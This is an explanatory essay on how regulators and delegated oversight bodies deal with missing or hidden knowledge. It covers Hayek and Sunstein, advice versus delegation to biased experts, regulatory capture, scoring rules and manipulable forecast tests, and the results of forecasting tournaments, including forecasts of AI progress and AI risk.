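# Information problems of expert regulators and delegated oversight bodies

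## What regulators do not know, and why they delegate

Governments oversee medicines, banks, aircraft and factories mostly through specialised bodies. A legislature passes a statute in general terms, an agency writes the detailed rules, scientists advise the agency, and auditors or laboratories check what firms report. A delegated oversight body is a regulator, auditor, committee, board or evaluator that checks others on someone else's behalf. The outside evaluators who now test AI models are a recent example. Governments set up such bodies largely because legislators lack the necessary expertise. Few legislators can judge whether a wing will hold or a drug will damage the liver, but an agency can hire people who can.

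Hiring experts eases the problem without removing it, because the engineers who know most about a particular wing usually work for the company that designed it. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows something relevant that the other does not. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, explain that a firm knows more than its regulator because it has more resources, manages production all the time, and deals directly with customers. Even an agency with excellent staff will depend on the firm for much of the information it needs.

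### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Regulators need some facts that nobody knows yet. No one can know the effects of taking a new drug for twenty years until some patients have taken it that long. Other facts depend on how people will respond to the rule itself. The economist Lynne Kiesling and the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argue in *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* that an agency could gather all existing information and still lack what it needs, because nobody yet knows how the market will adapt, which technologies will appear or how firms will work around the rule. Hurwitz and Manne (2020) take a similar view of why the US Congress delegates. They write that an agency knows more than a legislature of generalists, but rarely enough to find the best rule at the time it regulates. In their view, its more useful skill is to recognise the limits of what is known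 and write rules that can change.

Dispersed knowledge is different because people do have it, but thousands of them each hold a small, local and often unspoken piece, and no single office can collect the pieces. A third kind of missing information is held in one place by the regulated party, which has reason to hide or slant it. Examples include a firm's true cost of cutting its emissions and a poor safety test result.

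Expertise, money and legal powers help much more with some of these gaps than with others. When nobody yet knows a fact, money can pay for research and expertise can guide the choice of what to fund. The law can require a firm to run a trial before it sells a product, but a court cannot order anyone to hand over information that does not exist. When regulators do not know how people will react to a rule, the law can at least keep the rule provisional, with an expiry date, a pilot scheme or a scheduled review. States can also learn from each other's choices. Kiesling and Lee give the example of charging stations for electric cars: Florida let electricity utilities build networks at their customers' expense and reversed course by statute in 2024, Texas generally bars utilities from owning public chargers, and California divides the work between utilities and private operators.

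Expertise helps least with dispersed knowledge, since an official with a doctorate in engineering still doesn't know which machine in which workshop stood idle this morning. Governments can pay for surveys or use legal procedures to invite people to come forward. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, for example, requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and take public comments before finishing them. Lee (2023), in *Beyond APA Section 553*, treats this procedure as a flawed way to gather scattered information, because the comments are neither balanced nor complete. A government can also leave a decision to the people who have the knowledge, as when it taxes pollution and lets each factory decide how to respond.

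An agency's powers to demand documents, enter premises and prosecute false statements are strongest against hidden facts. How far those powers go depends on whether anyone can check the fact. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, separates two situations that economists model differently. In one, the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, as with a sealed laboratory record. In the other, the informed party can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it, as with an engineer's opinion that a design is safe enough. An agency that knows the laboratory record exists can order the firm to produce it, or assume the worst if the firm refuses. It can also order the engineer to give an opinion, but it cannot ensure that the opinion is honest. Expertise helps the agency work out which records ought to exist. The agency can spend money on inspectors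 and, as the economics of monopoly regulation shows below, on paying the firm to tell the truth.

### Hayek's argument and Sunstein's reply

The classic statement of the case about dispersed knowledge is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central planning of a whole economy. Hayek distinguishes scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His everyday examples of the second kind are a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows what is on offer this week, and somebody who notices a machine that others could use better.

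Hayek gave two reasons why people cannot simply pass this knowledge to a central office. Statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a particular decision may depend on those details. Circumstances also keep changing, so a plan based on last month's returns is already out of date. He concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decision, and that this person can learn from prices what he needs to know about everyone else. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and users around the world economise on it, most without learning why.

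Hayek accepted some regulation. Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian Behavioral Economics*, collects passages in which Hayek accepted bans on poisonous substances, limits on working hours, and direct regulation of harms that market prices do not capture, such as factory smoke. His argument is a stronger objection to an agency that tells each factory how to run its furnaces than to one that limits emissions.

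Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations under President Obama, defends regulators against Hayek in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Knowledge Problem* (2014) and again in *We Test* (2022). Sunstein accepts that officials often lack important facts, but writes that in everyday cost-benefit analysis they are "hardly making a stab in the dark". Industry gives them cost figures, which may be self-serving, but experienced officials know to discount the alarmist ones. For some hazards, existing research puts the number of deaths or accidents avoided within a fairly narrow range. He calls Hayek's passage on statistics a "mystification" when people apply it to regulation. Statistics can give an official most of the information needed to estimate how many refrigerator makers an efficiency standard will affect and what they will pay in total.

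Sunstein backs this with studies that compare agencies' forecasts with what happened later. In 2006, Winston Harrington looked at 61 US rules. The ratio of benefits to costs turned out about as forecast for 16, better than forecast for 24 and worse for 21. An earlier study by Harrington and colleagues covered 21 environmental and workplace safety rules, and found that agencies had overestimated costs for 13, got them about right for four and underestimated them for three, with one unclear. In 2005, the White House budget office reviewed 47 case studies and found that agencies had overestimated benefits in 40 per cent of them and underestimated benefits in 2 per cent.

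From these figures Sunstein concludes that agencies make many mistakes but show no systematic bias in one direction. The budget office's numbers on benefits fit that conclusion badly, since 40 per cent against 2 suggests a clear bias. Even an absence of bias would be a modest defence, because agencies can be right on average but wrong about most of their rules, as they were about 45 of Harrington's 61. Still, the agencies did much better than blind guessing, and researchers could compile the record only because costs and benefits are largely measurable. Sunstein warns that the studies cover a tiny fraction of the rules in force.

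Sunstein's remedies are better use of public comments, routine checks on old rules and, above all, testing in advance, by randomised trial where possible. One of his examples shows why expert opinion may need testing. Laboratory work suggested that talking on a mobile phone made a driver about four times as likely to crash. Economists then looked at the hours after 9 p.m., when cheaper calls led people to phone more, and found no rise in crashes. For cases where regulators cannot run a test and do not know the size of a benefit, his *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* recommends breakeven analysis, which means working out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the known cost and asking whether a benefit of that size is plausible.

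A Hayekian rejoinder on the blog Knowledge Problem argues that Sunstein treats knowledge, information and data as roughly the same thing, whereas Hayek was concerned with knowledge that never becomes data. It also argues that agencies get weak feedback, because a driver who is unhappy with the licensing office can't go to another one the way an unhappy diner can go to another restaurant.

Both sides have a case, partly because they have different questions in mind. Statistics are the right tool for estimating how much harm fine particles do to the lungs of a city's residents, because that is a question about averages over many people. Hayek's kind of question is which of four hundred factories can cut its emissions most cheaply next March, and the factory managers will know far more about that than the agency. Under an emissions tax, the agency estimates the harm per tonne and sets the tax,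 and each manager compares the tax with the cost of cutting. Sunstein recommends such tools because they divide the work this way. Somebody must still measure what each factory emits, however, and a manager who pays by the tonne has a reason to want the figure to be low.

### The chain from the public to the firm

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal, and the party that carries it out, which has interests of its own, the agent. The agent may have hidden information, which the principal lacks, such as the firm's real costs. The principal may also be unable to see what the agent does, such as how hard the firm's managers work to reduce those costs, which economists call hidden action.

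Oversight is a chain of several of these relationships. Voters elect legislators, who have their own careers to think about. Legislators hand the subject to an agency because they cannot follow it themselves, which also makes it hard for them to tell whether the agency handles it well. The agency asks an outside adviser to interpret the science or an auditor to check the figures. At the bottom of the chain, the firm makes the product, runs the plant and fills in the forms. The public is only a principal, while everyone in the middle is an agent to the party above and a principal to the party below. Authority passes down the chain, and information has to come back up through people who may each gain from altering it a little.

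A government must therefore check any checker it adds. An auditor may reduce what the agency fails to see inside the firm, but the agency must then find out whether the auditor did the work and reported it honestly. If the firm chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has two principals, the firm and the agency, that want different things. Hayek saw the same difficulty in expert bodies. He granted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge available, but said this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts.

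### Advice or delegation: a worked example

A principal who has found an expert can ask for advice and then decide, or let the expert decide. The standard comparison of these options starts with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which works out how much a biased expert can credibly tell a listener who knows about the bias. The advice in the model is cheap talk, meaning that giving it does not directly affect the expert's payoff and nobody can verify it at the time.

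Suppose an agency has to set a limit on a pollutant, on a scale from 0 to 1. As far as the agency knows, every point on the scale is equally likely to be the right limit. An expert knows the right limit exactly, but she comes from the industry and wants a limit 0.1 higher than the right one. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the limit the agency sets and the limit that side wants. Without advice, the agency does best to choose 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

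An agency cannot believe an exact number from an expert who wants a higher limit than it does. If the agency took every report at face value, an expert who knew the right limit was 0.5 would say 0.6 to get the limit she wanted. If the agency expected this and subtracted 0.1, an expert who expected the subtraction would add 0.2.

A vague report can be credible even when the expert wants a limit 0.1 higher than the right one. Suppose she can say only "low" or "high", and the agency sets a limit of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the right limit is 0.2, she wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "low". She would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" would raise the limit too far. If the right limit is 0.35, she wants 0.45 and says "high". She switches when the right limit is 0.3, because she then wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and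 0.65. The agency has no reason to change its limits either, because 0.15 is the middle of the range where she says "low" (0 to 0.3) and 0.65 is the middle of the range where she says "high" (0.3 to 1).

So the expert can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". When the agency knows only that the truth lies in a range of length L and picks the middle, its average squared error is L²/12. The truth falls in each range with probability L, so the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. A third message would not help, because the expert stays honest only if each range is longer than the one below it by four times her bias, here 0.4. Even if the lowest range had no length, three ranges would need 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long. A loss of 0.031 is the best case, because the expert may also talk at random while the agency ignores her, and neither would then gain by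 changing only their own behavior.

If the expert sets the limit herself, she always sets it 0.1 too high, and the agency's loss is 0.1², or 0.01, a third of the loss with advice. The agency gives up some control, but the decision uses everything the expert knows, most of which is lost when she only advises. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, gives this reason for delegating a decision to an expert whom the principal knows to be biased.

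The comparison changes as the bias grows. The last column of the table gives the loss when the expert decides but may not go above a cap. The best cap for the agency is 1 minus the bias.

| Expert's bias | What she can credibly say | Loss with advice | Loss if she decides | Loss if she decides under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
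| 0.10 | below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | below or above 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | nothing | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | nothing | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.25 advice becomes worthless, because the "low" range has shrunk to nothing and the expert would say "high" whatever she knew. Delegation still beats deciding alone until the bias reaches about 0.289, where the loss from delegation, which is the square of the bias, equals the loss of 1/12 from deciding alone. Beyond that point, an uninformed agency does better to choose 0.5 itself than to give a fully informed expert an unrestricted decision.

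Dessein's condition for delegation is that the conflict of interest must not be too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. If the agency already knew that the right limit lay between 0 and 0.5, its loss from deciding alone would fall to about 0.021, and delegation would be worse than deciding alone once the bias exceeded about 0.144. An agency that builds up knowledge therefore has less reason to defer.

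The cap makes delegation useful over a much wider range of biases. With a bias of 0.1, the agency would let the expert choose any limit up to 0.9. This restrains her only when the right limit is above 0.8, and the resulting error is small. Capped delegation is better than deciding alone until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point the cap is also 0.5 and the expert always chooses it, so the agency does no better than if it had decided alone. Many real delegations take this form, with a statute letting an agency choose freely within bounds.

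Dessein's result rests on assumptions that often fail in practice. One is that the agency knows exactly how biased the expert is. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, point out that when the principal is unsure of the bias, advice becomes more informative and may beat full delegation. They tested such a case in the laboratory. A manager and a better-informed worker faced three possible projects. In three states the two agreed on the best project, and in a fourth they wanted opposite things. In theory the manager should delegate fully when the chance of agreement is at least 70 per cent, rule out the worker's favourite project in the conflict state when the chance is between about 52 and 70 per cent, and leave the worker no choice below that. Managers did tighten restrictions when interests diverged more. But workers' messages were also more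 informative than the simplest version of the theory predicts, and neither a dislike of lying nor gullible managers seemed to explain it. Keeping the decision and listening to the expert may therefore be a better policy than the arithmetic above suggests.

The expert in the example also knows everything from the start, whereas real experts choose what to find out. An expert who holds the decision investigates what matters to her, while one who has to persuade somebody else may do better to learn things that are useful to both, since the listener will discount the rest. Deimen and Szalay (2017) show that advice beats delegation in the problems where this happens, which reverses the earlier ranking. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a theory of how leaders use expert bureaucracies, also finds tensions between an adviser's competence and the quality of advice a leader can expect.

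A regulator often has to approve or reject a product rather than pick a point on a scale. For such choices, *Accept or Reject* finds that useful advice to an uninformed principal leads to the same outcome as delegation. The expert recommends all the good projects and as many doubtful ones as the principal will tolerate, and a more biased expert gets more bad projects through. Keeping the final decision therefore gives an agency very little protection unless it has its own information to check the recommendation against.

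### Paying a firm to reveal its costs

In the cheap-talk model, no payment depends on the advice given. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, asked what a regulator can achieve by tying prices and subsidies to what the firm reports. Suppose a monopoly's product costs either 10 or 14 a unit to make, and the regulator cannot tell which. If the regulator sets the price at the reported cost, a firm with costs of 10 will report 14 and, if customers buy 100 units at that price, make a profit of 400. To get an honest report, the regulator has to let the low-cost firm earn that 400 anyway, through a subsidy. Economists call this payment an information rent. The regulator can reduce it by making the lie less profitable. If a firm that reports 14 must charge 15 and hand over the extra margin, and customers then buy only 90 units, lying earns the low-cost firm 4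 × 90, or 360, and the rent falls to the same amount. But if the firm's costs really are 14, its customers go without ten units that they valued at more than the cost of making them. Baron and Myerson also describe a policy that needs no cost report, in which the regulator promises the firm the whole gain to society and lets it set the price. The firm would choose the efficient price, but consumers would keep none of the benefit. This analysis assumes the regulator knows which costs are possible and how likely each one is, so the method can help when the firm is hiding its costs but offers little when nobody knows the range.

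### Capture

In the models above, the regulator shares the public's aims. Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests, or adopt the outlook, of those it regulates. In its cruder form, the industry influences the regulator through bribes, the prospect of a well-paid job later, or pressure from politicians it funds. The official knows what the public interest requires but does something else. In the terms of the worked example, the agency has acquired a bias, and the legislature now has the same problem with the agency that the agency had with the expert.

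Regulators can also be captured without taking money or favors from industry. If industry supplies every cost estimate, test result and technical briefing, even an honest and careful regulator will reach industry's conclusions. Sunstein calls this "epistemic" capture. He recommends public comment but sees this risk in it, because the most frequent and competent comments will come from people with money at stake.

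The two forms need different remedies. Higher pay, criminal penalties and waiting periods before an official may join the industry all make a regulator harder to buy. But an official whose only figures come from industry needs a second source, such as measurements by the agency's own staff or experts with a reason to disagree. *Expert knowledge and the administrative state* argues more generally that the reliability of experts depends on the institutions around them, and that a centralised bureaucracy needs competition and open dispute among experts to catch their mistakes.

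## Paying forecasters to be accurate

An agency that cannot check an expert's advice when it arrives can sometimes check it later. If an economist gives a bank a 5 per cent chance of failing this year, the agency will know by the end of the year whether the bank failed, and it can base the economist's pay on both the forecast and the outcome. With the right formula, the agency can expect the forecast to be honest.

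### How a scoring rule works

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

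Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70 per cent chance. If she says 70 per cent, she expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², which is 0.21. If she says 90 per cent, she loses less when the event happens but much more when it doesn't, so her expected loss rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and says r expects to lose q(1 − q) + (r − q)². Being honest makes the second term zero, and she can change the first only by learning more.

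Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome matters because, if the penalty were the plain gap, she would do best to claim certainty. Her average penalty would be 0.42 if she said 70 per cent, but only 0.30 if she said 100 per cent.

A forecaster can be honest and still know little about the events. Suppose three honest forecasters predict a set of events, 70 per cent of which will happen. The first knows nothing, says 50 per cent every time and scores 0.25. The second knows the overall rate, says 70 per cent every time and scores 0.21. The third has studied the events and can divide them into two equal groups, with chances of 95 and 45 per cent, which gives her an average score of about 0.148. The rule gives all three the same reason to be honest, and their scores differ only because some know more than others.

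The rule does give the second forecaster a reason to study. If the agency deducts $1,000 from her fee for each full point of Brier loss, lowering her loss from 0.21 to 0.148 is worth about $62 a question, and she will do the research if it costs her less than that. Payment can therefore bring in knowledge that research could uncover, but it achieves nothing if no available research would separate the two groups.

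On the same terms, saying 90 per cent instead of 70 costs her only $40 on average. A company that wants the higher figure could easily offer her more, so a scoring rule protects an agency only if the stakes are large compared with what the forecaster could gain elsewhere.

The forum post *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* points out that a Brier score is mostly meaningless without something to compare it with. It suggests, as one simple baseline, a naive forecaster who always says 50 per cent. But a forecaster can beat that baseline with little skill when the outcome is easy to predict. For example, someone who forecasts rain in a desert will get excellent scores by saying "almost certainly not" every day.

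### Passing a test without knowing anything

Before relying on a forecaster, an agency may want to test whether he knows anything. A common test is calibration. If he is well calibrated, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which he forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability he uses. Economists have shown that this test and a very large class of other tests have a serious flaw.

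Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, illustrate it with a simpler test of whether the average forecast is close to the share of days on which it rained. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass by keeping one running total of his forecasts, counting 100 per cent as 1, and another of rainy days. He says 50 per cent on the first day. After that he says 100 per cent whenever the forecast total is lower than the number of rainy days, and 0 whenever it is higher. Whatever the weather, the totals differ by exactly 0.5 at the end of each day, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true share. His forecasts would not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. If it rained at random on half the days, his Brier score would be about 0.5, twice what he would get by saying 50 per cent every time.

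Calibration is harder to fake, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can do it by choosing his forecasts partly at random. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a more general result for any test that examines one forecaster alone, gives a verdict in finite time, and will very probably pass anyone who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are. An ignorant forecaster who knows such a test in advance and can randomise his forecasts can pass it with the same high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

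The proof treats the test as a game against nature. If nature randomly picks the process that generates the weather, and the forecaster knows only the odds of each process, he can average the processes using those odds and report the resulting probabilities. The average is itself a process that could be true, so a test that always passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities must pass him too. He therefore has a good forecast for any odds nature might use. A minimax theorem, of the kind used for two-person games such as poker, then implies that a single random mixture of forecasts works whichever process nature picks.

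Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to testers with unlimited data and no deadline, provided the verdict depends only on the forecasts made and the outcomes observed. A tester who receives one forecast a day has no other information.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example of how a forecaster can cheat. Suppose the tester picks a benchmark, say a fair coin, and passes the forecaster if his theory gave what happened a higher probability than the benchmark did. Ten days of rain or no rain have 1,024 possible sequences, and the benchmark gives each a 1 in 1,024 chance. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a 1 in 1,023 chance. He fails only if the sequence he ruled out occurs, so he passes 99.9 per cent of the time.

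These theorems prove that a cheating strategy exists, but finding it for a complicated test might take more computing than a real charlatan could manage. Some theorists have looked for safe tests by assuming that charlatans have limited computing power. Agencies should still be wary of a track record that looks good on a single published criterion.

### Ways around the theorems

A tester can require the forecaster to state a complete theory at the start, giving a probability for every day after every possible history, instead of only daily forecasts. The tester can then use predictions about situations that have not arisen. Olszewski and Sandroni report that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing some tests of such a theory. But Pomatto notes that an ignorant forecaster can still manipulate the test if the verdict must come by a date known in advance.

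Another approach is to rule out some theories beforehand. If everyone accepts that a type of valve fails at a constant rate, the forecaster has to name a rate, and data from enough valves will show if it is wrong. Pomatto works out when such restrictions are strong enough. Roughly, averaging over all the permitted theories must produce predictions that no permitted theory would make, so that an ignorant forecaster can't pass the test by reporting the average. But the restriction can make the expert unnecessary. Olszewski and Sandroni observe that a tester who knew that much about the process could work out the rest from the data. Stewart instead lets a true expert fail when the truth is something the tester considered very unlikely. An agency may object to this, because it most needs to hear from an expert who is right about something nobody expected.

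In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) found the way around the problem with the most practical appeal, testing two forecasters against each other. The tester multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened, then compares the two products. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80 per cent every day, one forecaster knows this, and the other always says 50 per cent. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of the informed forecaster's product to the other's by 1.6, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4. After twenty days, sixteen of them wet, the ratio is about 47 to 1.

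An ignorant forecaster who is tested alone can pass by finding forecasts that the tester cannot distinguish from the truth. This no longer works when an expert is also reporting the true probabilities, because the tester can compare the two. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies together the probabilities given to the outcomes that occurred. Whatever the ignorant forecaster says and however he randomises, the expected value of his product divided by the expert's never rises above 1, so the chance that he ever gets ahead by 20 to 1 is at most 5 per cent.

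The result holds only if one of the two forecasters is informed. If neither is, the comparison picks whichever was closer or luckier. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, add that the test may fail to find the expert when the two sets of forecasts are close, which does little harm. It can also occasionally name the wrong person. They construct a test that never names the wrong person, but it must sometimes return no verdict and may need an infinitely long record.

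An agency may not care who the expert is as long as the agency's decisions improve. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, design a contract for that case. The decision maker follows the forecasts and pays the forecaster what he could earn elsewhere plus a small share of any gains. After a grace period, the decision maker dismisses him permanently if decisions have gone worse on average than they would have without him. An ignorant forecaster can accept the contract but can do almost no damage over a long enough run. The full result requires that the parties care as much about the distant future as about today, and that the decision recur many times. A central bank setting interest rates comes closer to meeting these conditions than a ministry deciding whether to license its first reactor.

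### What the tournaments found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the longest study of expert political forecasting and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected about 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question was whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each answer an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected past trends. They were hardly more accurate inside their specialities than outside. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory, and the more famous experts tended to be less accurate. Incentives may help explain the last finding, since broadcasters and newspapers reward a confident story and rarely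 check how it turned out.

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for a test of whether anyone could do better. Five university-based teams submitted daily probabilities on several hundred questions about world events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date, and IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. By Tetlock's account, the project beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. It then grouped its best 2 per cent, the "superforecasters", into separate teams, and most of them kept their lead the following year, which luck alone would not explain. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence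 now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Paying for accuracy had little to do with the project's gains. The volunteers received a gift voucher for taking part, whatever their scores. The gains came from scoring forecasts, identifying good forecasters, training people and combining their forecasts. All of that depends on a scoring rule, but the rule was mostly used to select forecasters and give them feedback.

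The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, brought 169 superforecasters and subject experts together in 2022 for a tournament on threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Four of them concerned AI, and the table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

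| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A single miss on a 2 per cent forecast would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2 per cent chance do happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they are not independent, since anyone who underestimated AI in general would get all four wrong.

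The subject experts look better informed in the table, but the superforecasters were more accurate on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Facilities that capture carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore owe as much to optimism about their own field as to knowledge. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

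Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Judged on individual forecasts, however, neither group beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the participants' median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change rule but not over the trend rule. Tetlock had found much the same about simple rules seventeen years earlier. The institute explains that the rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. But regulators most need forecasters when a trend is about to change.

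The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in an early round, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that one model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

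Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions about AI progress in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. These results make it hard to judge forecasters by their motives, because the company heads had the most to gain from exaggerating but also knew what was in their own laboratories.

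In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on an online forecasting platform, and others came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson 2026) found professional forecasters still slightly ahead of bots in the platform's separate comparison of the two. A government that once needed weeks and thousands of dollars for a team of superforecasters can now get a comparable forecast almost at once. But governments often have harder, conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if they cut police budgets, compared with leaving them alone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in November 2026 experts at the institute still thought AI systems worse than top superforecasters at such questions, about a year after the institute had found the systems significantly worse at them than at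 ordinary ones. Conditional forecasts are hard to score, whoever makes them, because if the government leaves police budgets alone, nobody learns what the cut would have done.

### Questions that resolve too late to pay on

Many of the forecasts a government would most like to buy concern events decades away. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's May and June 2026 estimates of the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

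A scoring rule gives an expert almost no incentive to report honestly how likely a catastrophe is by 2100. Suppose she believes the chance is 1 per cent but says 10 per cent to attract attention. If she must pay $1,000 for each point of Brier loss, the exaggeration costs her on average 0.09² × $1,000, or about $8, due in 2100. At 5 per cent interest, that is worth about 22 cents today. She will probably be dead by 2100, and if the catastrophe occurs, there may be nobody left to pay or collect the money.

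Small probabilities weaken the incentive to be accurate even when the date is near. The same experts put the risk by 2030 at 0.08 per cent with slow progress and at 1 per cent with rapid progress. The second figure is about twelve times the first, a difference that could well change what a government does. But a forecaster who believed one and reported the other would lose only about eight cents on the same terms. Logarithmic scoring rules work somewhat better here because they heavily penalise a forecaster who calls an event nearly impossible if it then happens, but they too can be applied only once the question resolves.

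One possible substitute is to trust the long-range views of people who do well on short-range questions. In a first check of this idea, using the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. The good short-term forecasters disagreed about how large the long-term danger was, so their scores could not settle the dispute. The evidence is thin, with only 38 questions over about three years, and the next batch resolves in 2030.

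Another substitute is to pay people for predicting what other people will think. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which pays each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the median of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If she expects the others to think hard and report honestly, her best guess at their answer is close to her best guess at the truth. The panel uses a related method for artificial general intelligence, which it defines roughly as affordable AI that beats nearly all professionals at work done without physical labour. The institute asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050.

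Such questions can resolve, but they reward agreement. If every forecaster shares a mistake, one who sees through it loses money by saying so. This is a real danger with AI, where superforecasters as a group were too low on all four benchmarks. The answers are also easy to misread. The panel asked its members what they would say in 2030 about the pace of AI, and the institute had to revise its report after readers pointed out that it had confused predictions about opinion with predictions about the world. The comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction.

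Even for near-term questions, the result can depend on the wording. Panellists gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released. A forecaster who predicted the government's action but not its timing would earn nothing for it.

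### Opposed interests, rival experts and plain ignorance

When outcomes come too late to score forecasts, an agency can try to get the truth from people who disagree. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) shows when this works, assuming that the parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Suppose a pesticide maker has run ten safety tests, seven of which went well, and the agency knows that there were ten. If the agency is sceptical and treats every missing result as a failure, the firm gains by showing all seven good results, and the agency learns the truth from a single interested party. A naive agency, which considers only the results it receives, would see the seven good results and approve the product. But if a rival manufacturer also has the file and wants the product banned, it will supply the other three, so even a naive agency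 will learn the truth.

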